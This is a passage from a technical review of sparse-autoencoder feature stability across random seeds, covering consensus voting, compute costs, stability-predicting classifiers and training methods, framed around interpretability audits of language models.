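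Song and colleagues warn that consistency is no substitute for faithfulness, which requires an explanation to correctly describe what the model computes. In an extreme case, if an auditor trains two SAEs with decoder directions fixed at the same random values, every feature has a decoder cosine of 1 with its counterpart, whatever the model has learned. The SAEs might still do fairly well on other tests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, language models running on reconstructions from SAEs with frozen random decoders did only modestly worse than those running on reconstructions from fully trained SAEs. The gap nearly disappeared when training could move the decoder directions slightly.

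Labels can be consistently wrong too. Song and colleagues found that SAEs with higher PW-MCC also had more similar automatic explanations across runs. This supports the match between features but not the accuracy of the explanations, because a language model that labels both features after reading similar texts will tend to make the same mistake twice. Li's named pairs nearly always had matching names, even when they failed the removal test. To check a label, the auditor needs evidence from outside the labelling procedure, such as whether the feature responds to texts written to contain the concept without its usual wording, or whether removing the feature changes the behaviour the label predicts.

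### Auditing regions instead of features

If unstable features are different axes for the same region of activation space, an auditor might avoid much of the loss by auditing the region as a whole. On GPT-2, that region largely recurs across seeds, so it could in principle pass a consensus rule even though the individual features fail it.

The region that Gerasimov and colleagues measured is too large to test whether a concept lies in it. Its effective rank is 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. If it filled that many dimensions evenly, even a random direction would have about 59–65% of its squared length inside it. The cosine between that direction and the closest direction in the region would be √0.59 to √0.65, or 0.77 to 0.81, so any concept, real or invented, would pass the usual threshold of 0.7. An auditor also can't label a region this large, because most tokens will have some activity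 in it.

Smaller regions would be more useful, but nobody has a reliable way to find them. In their simulation, Gerasimov and colleagues did recover some of the individual features hidden in a shared plane. They chose data points on which exactly one unstable feature was active and computed

h − ĥ + ĝ ≈ g

Here ĝ is what the unstable feature added to the reconstruction ĥ, and g is the true feature. If the SAE has learned all the other active features correctly, their contributions cancel, which leaves g. Clustering the results gave directions much closer to the true ones, but the method needs to know how many true features there are. When Gerasimov and colleagues froze the recovered directions and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction didn't improve, and they present the method only as a diagnostic. In a language model, the features of the middle group would leave errors that don't cancel.

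Li's results are also discouraging for small regions, because combinations of features rarely reproduced a missing feature. However, Li studied image models and did not test whether removing a whole region has the same effect in each run.

An audit could also check whether its conclusion recurs, even if the features don't. Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026) make a claim of this kind in *PHYSSAE* about small networks trained to solve physics equations. Only 1–2% of their SAE features matched across seeds at a cosine above 0.7, so a consensus rule would have discarded almost all of them. But they argue that removing the feature most closely tied to a physical quantity has a stable effect, with the change concentrated in a similar share of the solution each time.

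Their evidence doesn't support this. They measured stability across separately trained physics networks, not across SAE seeds, and their published procedure runs the removals with only the first of the three SAEs for each network. They also report a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the table they cite lists values from 0.11 to 0.33.

An auditor could test whether a conclusion depends on the seed by training several SAEs from different seeds, selecting features from each by the same rule, and repeating the whole analysis. In a honeypot audit, for example, the rule might pick the features whose activity on the test prompts increased most during the model's training. If suppressing the selected features made the model misbehave more often for every SAE, the conclusion would not depend on the seed, even if few of the features matched.

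## How many seeds are needed, and what does each one cost?

An auditor might train several SAEs to build a consensus set or to repeat a whole analysis. Two or three are enough to sort most of the features in a dictionary, but a firm claim about one particular feature can take dozens. The compute needed for each extra run depends mainly on whether the runs can share the language model's activations.

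### What a vote among runs can settle

A feature that reappears in each independent run with probability p has probability p^N of passing a unanimous vote among N other runs. A more lenient majority rule keeps a feature that appears in more than half of all the runs, including the one it came from, so the feature needs a match in at least one of two other runs, or at least three of five.

| Rule | p = 0.02 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.98 |
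|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2 other runs | 0.0004 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| All of 5 other runs | Under 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Majority, with 2 other runs | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.99 | Over 0.99 |
| Majority, with 5 other runs | Under 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.99 | Over 0.99 |

Two other runs are enough to sort features with p near 0 or 1. The unanimous rule keeps 96% of features with p = 0.98 and only one in 2,500 of those with p = 0.02. The rules differ more on features in between. With two other runs, a feature with p = 0.5 passes a unanimous vote a quarter of the time and a majority vote three quarters of the time.

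Extra runs also make a unanimous vote harder to pass. A feature has an even chance of passing at p = 0.71 with two other runs, at 0.87 with five and at 0.99 with 95. Under a majority rule, that value stays near 0.5 once there are more than a few runs, and extra runs only make the vote more reliable for features above or below it. An auditor who plans to add seeds later should therefore prefer a rule stated as a share of runs, because its meaning won't change as the number grows.

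How well a small vote works on a whole dictionary depends on how many features lie in the middle. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found 52% of features stable, 10% unstable and 38% in between. Assume that the stable ones have p = 0.98, the unstable ones p = 0.02, and the rest are spread evenly from 0.30 to 0.95, which reproduces the measured average of 0.75. A unanimous vote would then give these results:

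| Other runs | Stable features kept | Share of kept features that are stable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 76% |
| 5 | 90% | 87% |
| 9 | 83% | 93% |

With two other runs, about a quarter of the kept features are not stable by the 95% definition. They are not flukes either, since their average reappearance probability would be about 0.73. Using five other runs instead of two roughly halves their share but also loses a few more of the stable features. Lim and colleagues saw a sign of the same improvement with SAEs trained on Pythia-70m. Other properties of the features predicted the labels from five seeds better than those from three, as one would expect if the extra votes had removed some mislabelled features.

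This reasoning relies mostly on evidence from the dictionary as a whole. Considered alone, a feature that matches in five runs out of five might still have a p of only 0.55, because a feature with that p would match in all five one time in twenty. To rule out every p below 0.95 with the same confidence, an auditor would need 59 matches in 59 other runs. Five matches are convincing only if most features that recur five times are stable, as they seem to be on GPT-2. Whether that holds for features about deception or concealment is unknown.

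If each run has a probability p of containing a missing feature, an auditor needs five runs for a 95% chance that at least one contains it when p is 0.5, nine when p is 0.3 and 59 when p is 0.05.

Estimating p precisely also takes many runs. With N other runs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), so for p = 0.5 it is 0.22 with five other runs and 0.05 with 95. An audit that only has to decide whether to keep or drop each feature doesn't need that much precision.

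### Four, ten and ninety-six source runs

Gerasimov and colleagues built their pooled dictionary on GPT-2 from 4, 10 and 96 source SAEs, which directly tests how many runs a consensus set needs. With four sources, most of the selected features already had high estimated probabilities. The share of unstable features kept falling as they added sources, but they conclude that a modest number is enough. When they selected the least probable features instead, nearly all had estimates close to zero, whatever the pool size.

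A rough count suggests why as few as four runs work so well. A feature with p = 0.5 appears in only half the runs, so the runs together contain more distinct in-between features than any single run. Under the distribution assumed above, there would be about 8,700 stable features and about 11,000 in-between ones. Four runs would contain nearly all the stable features and over 90% of the in-between ones, giving about 19,000 candidates for the dictionary's 16,384 places. Pooling could then fill the dictionary without any unstable features, if it ranked the candidates correctly.

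Four runs are too few to rank features well. Each feature has only three other runs to match, so its estimated recurrence rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. An unstable feature with p = 0.05 gets at least one match 14% of the time, and then ties with features that recur in a third of all runs. Ten runs allow ten values, which separates most of these cases. Going from 10 to 96 runs makes the ranking finer but adds few recurring features that the smaller pool lacked.

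### The cost of one more seed

Let h have d entries, let the dictionary have n features, and let P be the number of parameters in the language model's layers up to the SAE. The encoder multiplies h by a matrix with dn entries, which takes about dn multiplications and as many additions, or 2dn operations. The decoder takes another 2dn. The backward pass, in which training works out how to change the weights, costs about twice as much as these two steps together. Training a dense SAE, one whose calculations include the inactive features, therefore takes about

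4dn + 8dn = 12dn

operations per token. The language model is frozen and needs no backward pass, so producing h takes about two operations per parameter, or 2P. If R seeds read the same activations, the total per token is

cost(R) = 2P + 12dnR

A measured run supports the SAE part of this formula. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that an SAE with 131,072 features processed a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, using 50.8% of their theoretical speed. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, where h has 3,584 entries, the formula gives 2.3 × 10¹³ operations per batch. Doing that many in 45 milliseconds would use about 52% of the chips' theoretical speed.

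Now take Llama 3 8B, with an SAE of 131,072 features halfway up. The model has 32 layers of about 218 million parameters each, so P is about 3.5 billion, and h has 4,096 entries. The following figures are arithmetic, not measurements:

| Item | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| Producing the activations (2P) | 7.0 billion |
| Training one SAE (12dn) | 6.4 billion |
| One seed in total | 13.4 billion |
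| Five seeds with shared activations | 39.2 billion |
| Five seeds in separate runs | 67.1 billion |

Five seeds take about 2.9 times as much compute as one, because each extra seed adds 48% of the compute needed for the first. With 8 billion tokens per run, one seed takes about 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations and five take 3.1 × 10²⁰. At 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about a fifth of the rated speed of an Nvidia H100, a single chip would need about six days for one seed and 18 days for five.

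The discount varies with the shape of the problem. A standard transformer layer has about 12d² parameters, so for an SAE above L layers the ratio of SAE cost to activation cost is roughly

12dn / (24d²L) = n / (2dL)

In the Llama case, n/d is 32 and L is 16, so the ratio is about 1 and an extra seed takes about half as much compute as the first. At the midpoint of a model twice as deep, with the same expansion, it would take only a third as much. With a million features on Llama 3 8B, the ratio would be about 8 and each extra seed would take nearly 90% as much. Sharing activations therefore saves the largest share of compute for narrow dictionaries in deep models, and very little for the widest dictionaries.

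### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes the auditor trains SAEs on only one layer. One pass through the model produces activations for every layer, but each layer needs its own SAE. If the auditor trained an SAE on all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, producing activations would take about 6% of the compute for one seed, and five seeds would take about 4.8 times as much compute as one.

Tuning can take more training runs than repeating the chosen setting across seeds. Song and colleagues trained 126 SAEs on Pythia-160M, covering seven SAE types at six settings each with three seeds per combination. An auditor who chose k for a single SAE type in the same way would train 18 SAEs, of which only three would have the chosen setting. Tuning with one seed and repeating only the chosen setting would take less compute, but the auditor would then have to choose k based on reconstruction alone.

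Better software can greatly reduce the compute needed for an extra seed. In a TopK SAE, most features are inactive on any token, and a sparse kernel (a routine that skips the zeros) avoids nearly all the decoder's computation and most of the backward pass. The encoder still has to score every feature, so the SAE's operation count could fall from 12dn towards 2dn. In the Llama case, five seeds would then take about 1.5 times as much compute as one. The saving in training time may be smaller, because chips handle scattered memory reads less efficiently than dense multiplication. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) experimented with sparse kernels for BatchTopK SAEs, but found no benefit in extending them to JumpReLU SAEs at the scale they were training.

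Storage matters if the seeds don't all train at the same time. Eight billion activation vectors from one place in Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes at 32-bit precision, according to Lieberum and colleagues. They calculate that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than producing them again. Reading them quickly enough is harder, since training a single SAE on that model needs more than a gibibyte per second. They had several training jobs share a server that reads each vector from disk once for all of them. They also say that producing activations on the fly is better when the settings are known in advance. A planned set of seeds meets that condition, so the seeds could all train side by side without storing anything.

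Sharing a live stream has a scientific drawback, because it also fixes the data order, which probably makes features easier to match. Reshuffling the text for each seed takes little extra compute when the activations are on disk. With a live stream, it means running the language model again for each seed, which brings the compute back to five times that of one run. Gerasimov and colleagues drew each batch at random from a store of about 262,000 activations and used the same random draws in every run. Giving each SAE its own draws would be a partial remedy that takes no extra compute, since it would change the order within the store but not over the whole text. In DeepMind's system the order varied anyway, because jobs that fell behind received the missed batches later.

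### What real projects have spent

The studies that measured recurrence could afford many runs because their models were small. In this table the last column is the 12dn formula multiplied by the number of tokens, without the cost of producing activations:

| Study | Model | Features per SAE | Seeds | Tokens per run | Operations per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m | 8,192 | 3 | 1 billion | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
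| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | 3 | 500 million | 8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 96 | 1 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 65,536 | 2 | 500 million | 9 × 10¹⁷ |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 9 | 8 billion | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Worked case | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | – | 8 billion | 5.2 × 10¹⁹ |

Training all 96 GPT-2 SAEs took less than a third of the operations needed to train one SAE in the Llama case. Nobody has trained SAEs from close to 96 seeds on a model as large as those developers now audit, so the detailed evidence about how likely features are to reappear comes from small models.

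At the lower end, repeat training runs are well within an academic budget. Song and colleagues trained each of their SAEs, even those on Gemma-2-2B, in under two days on a single A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. A second seed in that setup takes at most two more days on one chip, plus a few hours of CPU time for one-to-one matching.

Gemma Scope, a full suite of SAEs, contains more than 400 in its main release and more than 2,000 counting the versions with different sparsity. DeepMind trained the SAEs with about 16,000 features on 4 billion tokens each, those with about a million on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. At the speed quoted above, one SAE with 131,072 features would take about a day on eight chips. Lieberum and colleagues put the compute for the whole project at over 20% of that used to train GPT-3, and the stored activations at about 20 pebibytes. Google DeepMind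 (2024) puts the compute at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B. Both comparisons come to roughly 6 × 10²² operations, or about 3 × 10¹⁹ for each released SAE.

None of that money went to a second seed. Paulo and Belrose reported that every SAE in the collection started from the same one. The budget went to covering layers, widths and levels of sparsity. In a suite that covers every layer, training the SAEs costs far more than producing the activations, so a second seed for everything would probably have nearly doubled the cost. With only one seed, researchers can't use Gemma Scope alone to check which of its features recur. Comparing two of its SAEs with different sparsity settings is a poor substitute, because their shared starting point could make them agree for reasons unrelated to the model.

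The successor, by McDougall and colleagues, improves on this by including extra random seeds for part of its suite, which covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For ordinary SAEs, the extra seeds cover four layers of each model and only one of up to twelve combinations of width and sparsity. Their table doesn't list which combination they chose or how many seeds it has. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total, according to Google DeepMind (2025), but the team still repeated seeds for only a small part of the suite.

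This seems a sensible way to use a limited budget. Repeating a few SAEs at different depths can show roughly what share of features recurs in each part of the model, which varies a lot between layers. An auditor who relies on a particular feature from one of the unrepeated SAEs would still have to train a second SAE at that layer to find out whether the feature recurs.

### When a second run is worth its price

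Song and colleagues recommend repeated runs as standard when researchers are designing a new type of SAE, comparing types on a benchmark, or training SAEs for others to reuse. For a one-off study with an established design, they would accept spending the money on longer training or tuning instead. They consider two or three runs enough. That many runs give a stable PW-MCC but don't settle the status of any one feature.

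An audit fits both descriptions because it is usually a one-off study of one model, but other people act on its conclusions. Song and colleagues also answer the objection that good interpretations don't need consistent features. They grant that features from a single run are useful for exploration, but argue that claims meant to support safety verification need a defined and measured level of stability. On that view, an auditor could search for leads with one SAE and train a second before reporting a conclusion that depends on a particular feature.

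The alternative they mention is longer training. In the Llama case, the money for a second seed would instead buy 48% more tokens for the first. If the SAE has had little training, the extra tokens are the better purchase. In the Pythia-70m runs, a second seed at 50 million tokens would mainly have shown that both SAEs needed more training. On GPT-2, even ten times as much training beyond 1 billion tokens made little difference to the unstable share, so another 48% would have changed almost nothing. At that stage a second seed is the better purchase, because it would show which features recur, which extra training on the first seed cannot do.

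A second run is most useful when an audit ranks features, counts them, or concludes that one is absent. It is least useful for a suppression experiment, because the result doesn't depend on the SAE's list of features.

### Who could pay in an audit

Extra seeds cost the developer least, because it already has the model, the activations and settings that work. If it is training one SAE for an audit, it can train others from the same stream of activations. In the Llama case, two more seeds would roughly double the cost. They needn't delay a release, because the SAEs can be trained in parallel on more chips. But the developer has an interest in a reassuring result, so it should publish the number of seeds and the voting rule before training.

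An outside auditor faces higher costs and, if the model is closed, needs someone to provide either the weights or the activations. If the developer supplied activations from the worked case, the auditor would pay only for training the SAE, but would have to receive about 120 tebibytes at 32-bit precision and accept the developer's choice of text. An auditor with the weights could train one SAE on different text and compare it with the developer's. The two SAEs together would cost twice as much as one, compared with 1.48 times as much if they shared activations. The more expensive comparison is a stronger test, because a feature found in both SAEs has recurred despite changes in text and data order as well as seed.

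For models with public weights, a shared provider could train SAEs from several seeds once and let every later audit use them. Lieberum and colleagues say research outside industry is limited because a comprehensive suite of SAEs is expensive to train, and DeepMind released Gemma Scope to address this. Song and colleagues think repeated runs should be standard in some cases, including when SAEs will be reused.

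A provider's SAEs might still be useful after the model changes. McDougall and colleagues made their SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by further training the SAEs for the pretrained versions on conversations, which sped up training. An auditor could do the same with the SAE from each of a provider's seeds to get several SAEs for a new version of a model. The auditor would still have to match their features again, because the extra training could change which ones recur.

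## Can cheaper methods replace extra seeds?

An auditor who can afford to train only one SAE could try to predict, from that run alone, which of its features would recur with other seeds. The auditor could also train the SAE with a method that makes different seeds agree more often, so that fewer of its features are in doubt.

### Predicting recurrence from a single run

Lim and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a feature's stability from six statistics, all taken from the feature's own SAE.

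| Statistic | What it measures | AUROC alone | Loss in AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | Average cosine with the ten closest decoder directions in the same SAE | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Reconstruction contribution | Average increase in squared error when the feature is removed from a token where it fires | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Mean activation | Average strength when the feature fires | 0.780 | 0.037 |
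| Encoder norm | Length of the encoder row | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Activation frequency | Share of tokens on which the feature fires | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | The feature's activation threshold | 0.545 | 0.004 |

A feature was labeled stable if it had a match in both of the other two seeds, and unstable if it had a match in neither. Features with a match in only one got no label and were excluded from the classifier's data. Features that fired fewer than 100 times were also excluded, because the classifier could have scored well just by detecting dead features.

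AUROC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen stable feature a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three stable features score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unstable ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The stable feature has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

With all six statistics, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.869 on Pythia-70m SAEs with 64 active features per token, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency alone. When Lim and colleagues shuffled the labels, the score fell to 0.5, which is chance level. The statistics overlap a good deal. Reconstruction contribution alone predicts almost as well as crowding alone, but removing it from the full set barely lowers the score. The AUROC was lower, at 0.708, for SAEs with 256 active features, where few features recur.

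### Why crowded features recur more

Features with close neighbours recurred more often, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues expected. They thought training would have to find an isolated direction whatever the seed, but could rotate the features in a crowded region differently from one seed to the next.

They offer two explanations. Crowded regions may represent important concepts that attract many features in every run, while isolated features arise by chance from the starting weights. Or a crowded region may contain so many directions that another run is bound to have one within a cosine of 0.7, whether or not it is the same feature. Their activation check counts against the second explanation, because matched features fired on the same tokens, and did so most consistently in the most crowded regions.

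Crowding may also partly measure how much training a feature has had. A feature that has barely moved from its random starting direction would have no close neighbours and no match in another run. This would fit with prediction being easiest early in training, with an AUROC of 0.937 at 50 million tokens, when most features were still unstable. Comparing each feature with its own starting direction would test this without new runs.

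### Using the classifier on another model

The classifier would save an auditor money only if it worked on SAEs that had no labels of their own. Lim and colleagues tested this by fitting it on Pythia-70m and applying it elsewhere:

| Applied to | AUROC | AUROC when fitted on the target's own labels | AUROC of frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.846 | 0.852 | 0.571 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.819 | 0.831 | 0.556 |
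| GPT-2 small | 0.772 | 0.823 | 0.494 |

Before applying the classifier to a new model, they standardised each statistic using that model's own mean and standard deviation, which requires no labels. This made little difference on the Pythia models but was essential on GPT-2, where using Pythia-70m's means and standard deviations instead gave an AUROC of only 0.414. Reconstruction contribution varies 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70m, so with Pythia-70m's scaling it dominated the other five statistics and partly reversed the ranking.

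Classifiers transferred less well from short training to long training. One fitted on Pythia-70m SAEs after 50 million training tokens scored 0.697 on the same SAEs after 1 billion, and restandardising lowered this to 0.630. An auditor therefore can't save money by using labels from briefly trained SAEs.

### What an AUROC of 0.87 is worth

An auditor has to turn the scores into decisions about which features to keep. Assume that the scores of stable and unstable features follow two normal curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.869 then allows a cut-off that keeps about 79% of the stable features and 21% of the unstable ones. On Pythia-70m, 76% of the labelled features were stable, so 1,000 of them would divide roughly like this:

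| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 600 | 50 |
| Discarded | 160 | 190 |

About 92% of the features on the kept list are stable, but nearly half of those on the discarded list would have recurred. An auditor could use the score to gain some confidence in a feature but shouldn't use it to dismiss one.

These numbers also leave out the hardest cases. On Pythia-160m, about a fifth of the features had no label, because roughly 15% matched in only one of the other two seeds and 5% fired too rarely. The classifier can still score most of them, but nobody has checked what those scores mean. A feature for concealment could easily be in this group.

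One extra seed does much better than the classifier. By definition, a feature that recurs in at least 95% of runs has at most a 5% chance of being absent from the next one, and a feature that recurs in at most 5% has at most a 5% chance of appearing in it. Checking a second run therefore misclassifies no more than one in twenty features in either group, compared with about one in five for the classifier. The comparison is rough because the classifier's labels use a looser definition of stability, but the gap is large. The second run also gives the auditor an actual counterpart to put through a removal test.

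Lim and colleagues also needed three SAEs to get the labels for their classifier, though training these takes little compute on a model as small as Pythia-70m. Checking that the classifier works on the model being audited can take more. They tested it only on TopK SAEs from the middle layers of models with at most 410 million parameters. Checking it on a much larger model would require training a second SAE on that model, which would make the prediction mostly unnecessary. The classifier is more useful when a second run isn't possible, for example when an auditor is working with a published SAE that has only one seed.

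### Predicting from directions and from labels

Another way to predict recurrence is from a feature's decoder direction. Gerasimov and colleagues used a classifier that recognises unstable features by giving a weight to each of GPT-2's 768 coordinates. Its F1 score was 0.73 for features that never reappeared and 0.67 for those that reappeared in at most 10% of runs. If misses and false alarms were equally common, an F1 of 0.73 would mean that the classifier found 73% of the unstable features and that 27% of the features it flagged were flagged wrongly.

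The weights apply to only one layer of one model, because the coordinates mean different things in different layers. The labels also came from many runs on that layer, and an auditor with those runs could look up a feature's recurrence directly. The method would therefore help only with SAEs trained later on the same layer.

Gerasimov and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to judge stability from the automatic explanations alone. They showed it 50 explanations of stable features and 50 of unstable ones, labelled 0 or 1, without telling it what the labels meant. GPT-5 then classified 100 new explanations, also half stable and half unstable, and got 88% right. With only 100 cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 80% to 93%.

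A real dictionary isn't balanced in this way. In the GPT-2 SAEs, 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable, so calling every feature in these two groups stable would be right 84% of the time. If GPT-5 were 88% accurate on each group, about 40% of the features it called unstable would be stable. The features in between would add more errors.

The text-based method has a more serious weakness for audits. It probably relies on the tendency of unstable features to have explanations about spelling, but auditors look for features with explanations about concepts such as deception. GPT-5 would presumably classify most of those features as stable, including the unstable ones.

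### Penalties that settle ties

The other shortcut is to change the training, most simply by switching from TopK to L1 ReLU, whose penalty breaks ties between otherwise equally good dictionaries. In the GPT-2 comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, this raised the share of stable features from 52% to 81% with no extra compute, but reconstruction got worse. An auditor can't count on this gain everywhere, since Song and colleagues found TopK more stable than L1 ReLU.

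HierarchicalTopK is a compromise that trains one dictionary to reconstruct activations well at several values of k, which rules out some dictionaries that would do well at only one. With 64 active features, it explained 87.6% of the variance, and 72% of its features were stable and 3% unstable. An ordinary TopK SAE with 48 active features explained slightly more variance, 88.2%, but only 56% of its features were stable. HierarchicalTopK therefore improves stability more than lowering k does.

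Changing how the loss measures errors worked less well. Let r be the reconstruction error vector and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. Gerasimov and colleagues replaced the usual squared error with

rᵀ(Σ + λI)^(−α) r

where λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse well behaved. At α = 0 this is the ordinary squared error. As α rises towards 1, errors count for more in directions where the activations vary little. The idea was that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and so may lie in directions that ordinary training neglects. Raising α did reduce instability, but reconstruction became substantially worse.

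### Fewer features, or the same features in order

Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the squared size of the weights to TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m. Because every decoder direction has length 1, the penalty can shrink only the encoder rows, and a row that contributes too little shrinks to zero. The share of live features that recurred under the strict matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%.

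Most of the features died in the process, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 in the SAE with 40 active features per token. If 35% of those were shared, that would be about 600 features, compared with about 330 for 2% of the full dictionary. The number of shared features may therefore have less than doubled, even though the share rose more than seventeenfold. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, but they didn't train an unpenalised SAE of about that size to check whether the penalty adds anything else.

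The surviving features were better for steering. An automatic judge found that steering had the expected effect in 13.0% of trials, up from 6.3%. But these trials used only features with a valid explanation, and 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE had none. Jedryszek and Crook say that the number of dead features limits any use that needs comprehensive coverage. Searching for signs of deception needs such coverage.

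Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, tried to make every run learn its features in the same order. Their loss repeatedly cuts the feature list off after a random position ℓ and asks the features before the cut to reconstruct the activation alone:

L = Σ_ℓ p(ℓ) ‖h − W_dec Λ_ℓ z‖²

Here p(ℓ) is the probability of cutting at position ℓ, and Λ_ℓ sets every activation after that position to zero. Early features are used in almost every reconstruction, so training moves the most useful features to the front. The method extends Matryoshka SAEs, which use only a few cut-off points.

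In a simulation with 100 true features in 80 dimensions, matched features from different seeds had an average cosine of 0.66 for ordered SAEs and 0.57 for TopK. The gain was larger for the average cosine with the true features, which was 0.81 for ordered SAEs and 0.48 for TopK. On Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 features, the ordered SAEs agreed more about the position of features, but their average similarity across seeds was lower than that of the Matryoshka SAEs. Their advantage over the version with random cut-offs ended somewhere between the 1,024th and 2,048th feature. The ordered SAEs had slightly worse reconstruction, so Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints with similar losses.

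Of the disagreements between runs, differences in feature order matter least, because matching already removes them. If two runs describe a plane with different axes, sorting the axes doesn't make them the same. Agreement did improve for early features, but mostly for common concepts. An auditor looking for a rare concept would probably find it late in the list, where agreement got worse.

### Solving for the activations

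Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, blame the encoder. An ordinary encoder estimates all the activations in a single step, and training then adjusts the decoder to suit those imperfect estimates. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each token it does the following:

1. Search for the non-negative activations that minimise the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, using 30 steps of a standard algorithm.
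2. Keep the features that came out active, and refit their strengths without the penalty, which removes the shrinkage.
3. Update the decoder, with an extra penalty on features that fire together and point in similar directions.

Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL on two vision models and two language models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. Matched decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.84 across seeds, and the activations of matched features had an average correlation of 0.78. These are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six other SAE types, but 1.9% and 13.3% above the best other type on each measure, which is a fairer comparison. ConSDL's reconstruction was about as good as that of the other types.

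These runs were also more independent than those in most studies, because each seed changed the order of the data as well as the starting weights. But the better agreement doesn't make the matched features interchangeable. A pair with the average cosine and correlation would have a layer error of at least about 1 − (0.84 × 0.78)² = 0.57, far above the limit of 0.25 that Li used to predict whether removing either feature has the same effect.

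Removing parts of the method showed that solving for the activations isn't enough. On Pythia-160M, with 12,288 features, that step alone gave an average cosine of 0.29 and left 9,767 features dead. Adding the refit raised the cosine to 0.84, but about 3,200 features were near-duplicates. The full method had a cosine of 0.81 and almost no near-duplicates. So most of the improvement on this model came from the refit, which may be why Nelson and colleagues saw no gain there from a better encoder.

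On Pythia-160M, ConSDL took 8 to 10 times as long to train per token as TopK and needed about 12 times as many operations, not counting the language model. In the Llama 3 8B case from the previous section, one ConSDL run would take about 84 billion operations per token, compared with 39 billion for five TopK seeds that share activations. Replacing extra seeds with ConSDL therefore wouldn't save compute. Choi and colleagues also haven't shown that ConSDL's gains hold for models with billions of parameters.

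### Agreement that training builds in

Agreement between seeds is useful because it can be a sign that the features are right. In simulations with known features, Choi and colleagues found that methods with more agreement between seeds also recovered the true directions better, with a correlation of 0.90. But those runs were independent, and two runs from the same seed would agree perfectly whether or not their features were right.

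Archetypal SAEs come close to this. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, designed them for vision models. The method first groups the activations into clusters with the k-means algorithm and stores the cluster centres as the rows of a matrix C. Each feature's direction must then be a weighted average of the centres:

D = WC

where D has one row per feature, and each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. A relaxed version lets each direction move a limited distance away from this average. Tying the features to real data in this way was meant to make them more stable.

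Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that the runs in the original comparison had identical decoders before training, because they shared the same cluster centres and each feature started exactly at one centre. The runs did differ in their encoder weights and data order, so the comparison shows that the features don't drift far apart, but not that runs with different starting decoders would find the same features.

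To test that, Brzozowski and Chung trained SAEs on Pythia-160m for 50 million tokens and tracked the average distance from each feature to its closest match in another run, measured as 1 minus the cosine:

| SAE | Starting decoders | Distance after training |
|---|---|---|
| Archetypal TopK | Identical | 0 |
| Archetypal TopK | Random | About 0.35 |
| Ordinary TopK | Random | About 0.17 |

The archetypal constraint made agreement worse when runs started from random initializations. Brzozowski and Chung call agreement at the end of training "stability", and use "stabilization" only for runs that start apart and come together. Only stabilization is evidence that the runs agree because of the data. The distances in the table are for one layer of Pythia-160m, though Brzozowski and Chung also ran stability experiments on the vision model DINOv2. Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive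 reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text, and Choi and colleagues left archetypal SAEs out of their comparison because they couldn't get stable enough results.

Brzozowski and Chung found a second problem with how the scores are calculated. If activations lie far from zero, every cluster centre points in roughly the same direction. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, but after subtracting their mean, (3, 0), they point in opposite directions. On Pythia-160m, the average cosine between cluster centres was 0.36 before subtracting the mean and almost zero afterwards. The original paper describes standardising the activations, which would remove the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no standardisation step in the public code.

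Mutual feature regularisation builds agreement into training more directly. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, train two SAEs in parallel and encourage them to learn similar features, reasoning that features found by several SAEs are more likely to be real. That reasoning holds only if the SAEs find the features independently. If many pairs of axes describe a plane equally well, a penalty on disagreement leads both SAEs to the same pair without worsening reconstruction, but another two SAEs trained together could settle on a different pair.

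The method might still produce better features, but its two SAEs count as one run. To get evidence of recurrence, an auditor would have to train a second pair from new seeds and match features between the pairs. Jedryszek and Crook describe a distillation method with a similar limitation. It retrains an SAE repeatedly, freezing the most important encoder directions and carrying them into each new cycle. It ended with a core of 197 features out of 65,000. These features stayed important across cycles, but that doesn't show that a fresh run would find them.

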